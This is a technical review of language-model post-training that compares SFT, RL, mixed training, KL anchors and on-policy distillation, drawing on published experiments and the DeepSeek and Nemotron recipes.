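A comparison with sequential training is informative only if RL starts from a well-chosen SFT model, and accuracy after SFT is an unreliable way to choose that model. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* made this point, and the experiments with PEAR showed how much the SFT method can change the result of the same RL. Ding and colleagues recommend using the lowest loss on held-out demonstrations as a guide. Across their five SFT datasets, this loss had a correlation of −0.90 with the best ceiling, although five points are few.

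A mixed method can beat a badly chosen sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning even if mixing itself has no benefit, as happened with the faulty baselines. The corrected comparison used only one SFT recipe for the sequence, and a better recipe might widen the sequence's lead over mixed training.

### Mixing static data and samples throughout training

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from mixing fixed text and the model's own responses across pretraining, midtraining and RL. Midtraining is a phase after pretraining that uses a smaller, curated set of text. The paper cites LUFFY and CHORD as evidence for combining demonstrations with RL but does not discuss the corrected baselines from Limozin and colleagues.

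The method depends on MaxRL, a form of RL that maximises the logarithm of the success rate p instead of p itself. For pass-or-fail rewards, its gradient is

gradient of log p = average, over the model's correct responses, of the gradient of log π(y|x).

With MaxRL, an RL update is SFT on the model's own correct responses. In the two-response example, its gradient on A's logit is 0.8, the same as for SFT on A. In practice, the program samples 16 responses and weights each correct one by the inverse of the share that are correct. If two are correct, each gets a weight of 8. If none are correct, the prompt still produces no update, so MaxRL does not solve the problem of sparse reward.

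Sampled responses and fixed text can now share one loss, averaged over all tokens in the batch. The weight of imitation follows from the amount of text:

λ = fixed-text tokens / sampled-response tokens,

where λ multiplies the average loss on the fixed text. If that text makes up 5% of the tokens, λ is about 0.053.

#### Puzzles

In a controlled experiment, Song and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens of general text and 510 million tokens of worked solutions to puzzles about which person lives on which floor. RL then used puzzles that combined the clues in new ways. Staged training used the general text first, then the solutions, then RL. Mixed training added the solutions to the last fifth of pretraining and to every RL update.

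The best staged run solved 24.5% of puzzles the same size as those in the demonstrations and 16.9% of larger puzzles. The best mixed runs did better on both, and also on puzzles larger than any in training. On the two main tests, staged training gave the best accuracy at intermediate compute budgets, while mixed training did so at larger budgets.

Mixed training's advantage may come partly from how the best runs were selected. Song and colleagues compared the best of 25 mixed combinations with the best of six staged ones, and the staged scores on the smaller puzzles ranged from 12.2% to 24.5%. A wider search might have found a better staged run. The staged model that was most accurate before RL rose from 2.1% to 12.2%, while the one that finished best rose from 1.9% to 24.5%. The shared loss does not seem essential, because a conventional sum of two separately averaged losses often did better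 on the larger puzzles.

The difference in retention was much larger. Before RL, the mixed models' loss on held-out general text was at most 2.540 nats per token, compared with 2.537 for a model that had seen no puzzles. The staged model with the best final puzzle score had a loss of 12.4. Guessing uniformly among the tokenizer's roughly 50,000 tokens would give about 10.8, so this model predicted ordinary text worse than chance. The gentlest staged setting reached 4.1. Staged training used no general text while the model learned the puzzles, and adding some would be a simple fix that does not require mixing in RL.

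#### Mathematics with general text

The more realistic experiment used a model with 760 million parameters that had finished pretraining and midtraining. RL used about 12,000 mathematics problems. Song and colleagues also used 240 million tokens of web text, mathematics, code and reasoning examples, before RL in staged training and during RL in mixed training. SciQ is a set of science questions. The last column gives coding accuracy after a further 4,000 RL updates on programming problems.

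| Training | Mathematics | Coding | SciQ | Coding after coding RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.2% | 16.5% | 51.0% | not tested |
| RL with no added text | 24.8% | 20.3% | 50.2% | not tested |
| Staged | 24.2% | 20.6% | 53.0% | 26.4% |
| Mixed, 0.5% of tokens | 24.3% | 16.5% | 62.0% | 27.0% |
| Mixed, 2% | 24.0% | 15.4% | 67.0% | 27.9% |
| Mixed, 5% | 23.9% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 28.8% |

Mixing did not improve mathematics, the rewarded task, and it made coding worse at first. It helped with general knowledge and later learning. The SciQ gains may partly reflect better answer formatting, since the test accepted only a correctly placed answer label. On MMLU, which was scored by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, 5% mixing reached 40.8% and staged training 37.5%.

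Mixed training had a modest lead over staged training after coding RL. With 5% mixing, the lead was 2.0 points on a test of 164 problems (about 3 problems) and 2.9 points on a test of 378 (about 11 problems). The mixed models started this phase behind the staged model, but all of them finished ahead of it on both tests.

Lowering the share of fixed text from 2% to zero by the middle of training, while keeping the same 0.5% average, recovered some of the lost coding accuracy, which rose from 16.5% to 18.9%. SciQ reached 64.3% and mathematics 24.8%. A temporary anchor can therefore have lasting benefits, although the held-out loss rose again after the mixing stopped.

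Song and colleagues also tried replacing the text with a KL penalty towards the starting model, at three strengths. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting, but the strongest substantially lowered mathematics accuracy. None of the penalties matched the mixed runs on both general knowledge and mathematics, though the weaker ones gave better coding accuracy. InstructGPT's developers had found much the same when they tried replacing pretraining text with a stronger KL penalty.

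### Why the results differ

These studies' accuracy results on the rewarded mathematics task conflict less than their titles suggest. The corrected comparisons favour fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, while Song and colleagues found that mixed and staged training performed about equally well. Most of the disagreement is about the purpose of the anchor.

In the work of Limozin and colleagues and Ding and colleagues, the demonstrations teach the skill that earns the reward, so once the model has that skill, it has little more to gain from imitating the demonstrations. In the 760-million-parameter experiment, the fixed text covers many other subjects and protects abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Fernando and colleagues' theorem against long sequential training also concerns a model that must do well on two losses at once, so it gives no reason to expect mixing to do better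 when only the reward counts.

The methods in these studies also differ in how strongly they imitate demonstrations. In the corrected comparison, SFT processed about 138,000 demonstrations, counting repeats, while LUFFY processed 64,000 and ReLIFT about 8,800. In the experiments of Ding and colleagues, SFT used a learning rate of 0.00001, HPT used half that rate, and LUFFY and SRFT used a tenth of it. Such differences can affect results, since SRFT's low SFT learning rate and larger batch together lowered the score by 5.5 points. The mixed methods may therefore trail because they imitate too weakly, rather than because they combine the signals. HPT, which takes full SFT steps on failed prompts, was the best mixed method on both Llama models, which is consistent with this explanation. Neither study tested the explanation by giving a mixed method as much imitation as SFT followed by RL received.

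The starting model determines how much imitation is necessary. Fine-tuning followed by RL had a small lead on the mathematics-trained Qwen model and a very large one on Llama, which rarely solved a problem before training. The model in the 760-million-parameter experiment solved 12% of the mathematics problems in one attempt and 58% within 32 attempts, so RL could begin without demonstrations, and the added text could serve another purpose.

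More compute favoured staged training in Ding and colleagues' study and mixed training in the puzzle experiment, probably because the supply of data differed. Ding and colleagues had 889,000 demonstrations, and longer SFT continued to help. The puzzle experiment had a fixed set of solutions. At the higher learning rate, going from two passes over them to four before RL lowered the final score of staged training from 24.5% to 15.2%, while the best mixed runs benefited from reusing the same solutions during pretraining. Mixing may therefore be more useful when demonstrations are scarce and a separate SFT phase would overfit them.

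The result of a comparison also depends on the score used. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes a method that takes an SFT step and an RL step in parallel from the same parameters, with a separate optimiser for each. It solved more problems than SFT or RL alone when the model had several attempts, but fewer when it had only one. It also kept general abilities at the level of RL alone, while every recipe with a dedicated SFT phase lost 5 to 8 points. The corrected comparisons measured single-attempt accuracy, on which this method did worst.

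## What published recipes for large models do

The controlled comparisons used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Developers of much larger models can rarely afford to train the same model twice, but some publish technical reports on their training. These reports show which schemes are workable at scale, but not that another scheme would have done worse, because developers usually change the data, the base model and the algorithm together for each new model. Developers also borrow from one another, so a method that appears in several reports has not passed several independent tests.

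The table compares five recipes from two companies. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) come from DeepSeek, whose largest model here has 1.6 trillion parameters. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) come from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Specialists are copies of a model, each trained on one subject.

| Model | Stages in order | Anchor to other models |
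|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, RL, SFT, RL | Weak KL penalty with a moving reference model |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | RL for each specialist, training on the specialists' outputs, one RL stage on all subjects | KL penalty whose strength varies by subject |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | SFT, two RL stages, on-policy distillation, four more kinds of RL | KL penalty only in RL on human preferences; distillation from earlier checkpoints |
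| DeepSeek-V4 | SFT and RL for each specialist, on-policy distillation into one model | KL divergence from the specialists |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | SFT, RL on all subjects, two rounds of on-policy distillation | KL divergence from specialists and from a frozen copy of the model |

None of the objectives published for these five models adds an SFT loss to the reward. The models go through SFT in separate stages, and the anchors used in later training apply to each model's own responses. Some earlier recipes did use an imitation loss during reward training. InstructGPT added a loss on pretraining text to PPO, and Llama 3 added a likelihood term to DPO in 2024.

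The leading closed laboratories publish few such details. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, cites an estimate that post-training and RL grew from 5% to 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute between early 2024 and late 2026. This evidence therefore omits much of the largest-scale practice.

### Alternating SFT and RL in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek first trained a separate model, R1-Zero, with RL alone. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 was meant to fix these faults and to do better on tasks such as writing. Its training had four stages:

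1. SFT on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style.
2. RL with automatic checks of the answers and a reward for keeping to one language.
3. SFT on reasoning examples selected by rejection sampling, which keeps only good responses, together with examples of other tasks.
4. RL for 1,700 steps on reasoning and general requests.

The scores after each stage show how the alternation affected performance. Aider tests code editing, AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses, and IF-Eval tests how well the model follows precise instructions.

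| Test | R1-Zero | First SFT | First RL | Second SFT | Second RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, mathematics | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Aider | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The first RL stage mainly improved reasoning, raising AIME by 15 points but IF-Eval by only 0.3. Code editing improved most in the second SFT stage, and AlpacaEval improved most in the second RL stage. The stages differed in data as well as loss, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of alternating between SFT and RL.

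The finished R1 model also scored 9 points lower than R1-Zero on CNMO, and 71.5 against R1-Zero's 75.8 on GPQA-Diamond. These results are consistent with DeepSeek's reason for skipping SFT in R1-Zero, the hypothesis that human reasoning patterns limit exploration. But R1 was also trained for goals that R1-Zero was not, and in a separate test, the reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered performance.

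### Where developers keep the KL penalty

R1-Zero and the first RL stage of R1 used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. A moving reference slows the policy's drift but does not limit how far it can drift from the starting model. If training reached the optimum in every 400-step period, each period would reweight the policy by the same exponential function of the reward. After the 26 periods in R1-Zero's 10,400 steps, the policy would be the same as one trained to the optimum against a fixed reference with a weight of about 0.00004.

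R1's first RL stage also used loose PPO-style clipping. With ε set to 10, a token's probability could rise to 11 times its previous value on one batch before clipping stopped the increase, compared with 1.2 times at the common setting. DeepSeek found that a lower ε removed the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one could make training unstable.

DeepSeek was more cautious with learned rewards. It used reward models for general requests only in the last 400 steps of the final stage, because longer training on them could lead the policy to exploit their errors. This is early stopping, which had much the same effect as a KL penalty in experiments by Gao and colleagues.

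DeepSeek-V3.2 kept the KL penalty but changed its estimator. GRPO's usual estimate contains the ratio π_ref/π for each sampled token. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.001, the ratio is 100. The gradient then raises the token's log-probability with a strength of 99, before multiplication by β. DeepSeek multiplies the estimate by π/π_old, where π_old is the policy that generated the text. On freshly sampled text, this changes the strength to log 100, or about 4.6, which is the correct value for KL(π‖π_ref). *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the original estimator's unbounded weights could make training unstable, although Shah and colleagues had found that estimator stable in their smaller runs.

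DeepSeek also found that different subjects benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. It reports no scores for this comparison.

Yang and colleagues removed the penalty from every RL stage of Nemotron-Cascade 2 except the one on human preferences, where they set it to 0.03 to preserve abilities in other areas. That is close to InstructGPT's 0.02. The preference stage lasted only about 30 steps. In every RL stage, they took a single gradient step on each batch, so the policy being updated was always the one that had generated the responses.

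The pattern fits the theory of over-optimisation. An automatic check of a mathematical answer has fewer errors to exploit than a learned model of human preferences, so there is less need to constrain the policy. Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, broadly accepts this and adds that models trained on checkable rewards change their behaviour selectively, for example by learning mathematics without getting worse elsewhere. He also notes that the report on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, never mentions a KL penalty in its RL objective.

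Some developers drop the penalty for reasons unrelated to how well it works. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics, removed it because the policy and a reference model did not both fit in the memory of two GPUs. A missing penalty is therefore weak evidence that a developer tested one and found it harmful.

### On-policy distillation as an anchor

In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) writes a response, and another model (the teacher) scores every token. The version in the Nemotron models works as follows:

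1. The student samples a response to a prompt.
2. The training program selects the teacher for that prompt's subject.
3. The teacher computes the probability it would have given each token, without writing anything itself.
4. Each token gets the advantage log π_teacher − log π_student.
5. A policy-gradient step raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of the others.

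On average, this reduces KL(π_student‖π_teacher) at each position in the student's own text. Suppose three tokens could come next:

| Token | Student | Teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.85 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The average advantage under the student is −0.41, so the divergence is 0.41. When the two models assign the same probability to every token, all the advantages are zero, and so is the update.

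Ordinary SFT on a teacher's outputs is also a form of distillation. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows that it uses the teacher's text to estimate the forward divergence. On-policy distillation uses the reverse divergence and the student's text. It therefore combines dense supervision, which GRPO lacks, with training on the model's own responses, which caused less forgetting than SFT in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments.

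Unlike GRPO, it also produces an update when every sampled answer is wrong. It does not require comparing answers within a group, and in tests for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), sampling several responses per prompt worked no better than sampling one.

RL with a KL anchor minimises KL(π‖π*), where π* is the tilted reference model. If a teacher has already reached π*, a student distilled by minimising its divergence from that teacher optimises the same objective. The student gets a signal on every token instead of the single reward per response that the teacher learned from.

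The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student, in which case distillation serves only as an anchor. Yang and colleagues saw that some RL stages shortened the model's reasoning and could make it worse at mathematics, so they used the original SFT checkpoint as the teacher for mathematics. They used a specially trained checkpoint for human preferences and the checkpoint after the first two RL stages for the remaining subjects. On mathematics prompts, this method is equivalent to the usual KL penalty towards the SFT model, without a reward.

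NVIDIA made this role explicit in Nemotron 3.5 Super. Some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps of distillation and then fell. The first round therefore concentrated on subjects that improved early and tended to regress, and the second on slower ones. In each round, the training program sent some prompts to a "self-anchor", a frozen copy of the student from the start of that round:

| Round | Steps | Prompts for specialists | Prompts for the self-anchor |
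|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 95% | 5% |
| Second | 40 | 90% | 10% |

The second round also used the self-anchor on reasoning and tool-use prompts, where the first round had used specialists. This protects those abilities on the prompts that exercise them, which InstructGPT's KL penalty did not do. The self-anchor serves a similar purpose to InstructGPT's pretraining text, but without training on outside text.

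DeepSeek-V4 distills from more than ten teachers with a more exact method, which compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Scoring only the sampled token gives a noisy gradient. In the example, the update to B's logit is 0.33 if the student samples A, 0.59 if it samples B and 0 if it samples C. Comparing the whole vocabulary gives the average, 0.38, every time. DeepSeek reports that the sampled version often causes instability. NVIDIA used the sampled version in all three of its models, so the extra computation is evidently not essential.

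A teacher corrects only what the student writes, so it cannot demonstrate a good solution that the student never begins. This is one reason to run SFT first. The teacher may also give poor feedback on text unlike its own. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) argues that the supervision becomes less reliable later in a student's response. Yang and colleagues reduced the mismatch between teacher and student by choosing teachers that were all trained from the same SFT model as the student.

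### Distillation compared with RL

Yang and colleagues compared distillation with RL from the same starting checkpoints. When they trained on mathematics alone, GRPO raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 89.9% to 91.0% in 25 steps, and distillation reached 92.0% within 30. The difference was larger on ArenaHard, a test of responses to difficult requests:

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
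|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RL on human preferences | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RL on human preferences | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

With the recipe's batch sizes, the distillation run would have used about 27,000 responses and the longer RL run about 328,000. But the teacher for human preferences had also been trained with RL, and the comparison leaves out the teacher's training. The results show that distillation can quickly transfer an ability that some model already has, but not that it replaces the RL that produced the ability.

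Developers also disagree about whether RL on many subjects at once needs replacing. *DeepSeek-V3.2* credits a single mixed RL stage with balancing different abilities and avoiding the forgetting that comes with separate stages. For V4, DeepSeek replaced that stage entirely with distillation, which it says avoids the performance losses that mixed RL and parameter merging often cause. NVIDIA's objection to mixed RL in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* is that with many subjects, each gets too few examples per batch. Neither company published scores for the same model trained both ways.

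*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes such a test on a small scale. The test started with SFT of Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples. From there, one approach trained a single model with RL on five subjects together, and the other trained five specialists and combined them. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks. The hours include training the specialists but not the shared SFT stage.

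| Method | Average score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 48.0 | none |
| RL on all five subjects | 61.2 | 10,051 |
| Specialists, best merging of parameters | 61.0 | about 15,800 |
| Specialists, SFT on their outputs | 60.5 | not reported |
| Specialists, on-policy distillation | 61.6 | 17,230 |

On-policy distillation scored highest, but it led mixed RL by only 0.4 points and took 71% more computing time. When the specialists' RL steps were halved to make the budgets similar, mixed RL led by 4.15 points on average. This result doesn't support DeepSeek's reason for abandoning mixed RL, although conflicts may grow with more subjects, larger models and tasks that take hours. Separate teams can also train specialists in parallel and adjust each teacher's share later, a practical advantage that the scores don't measure.
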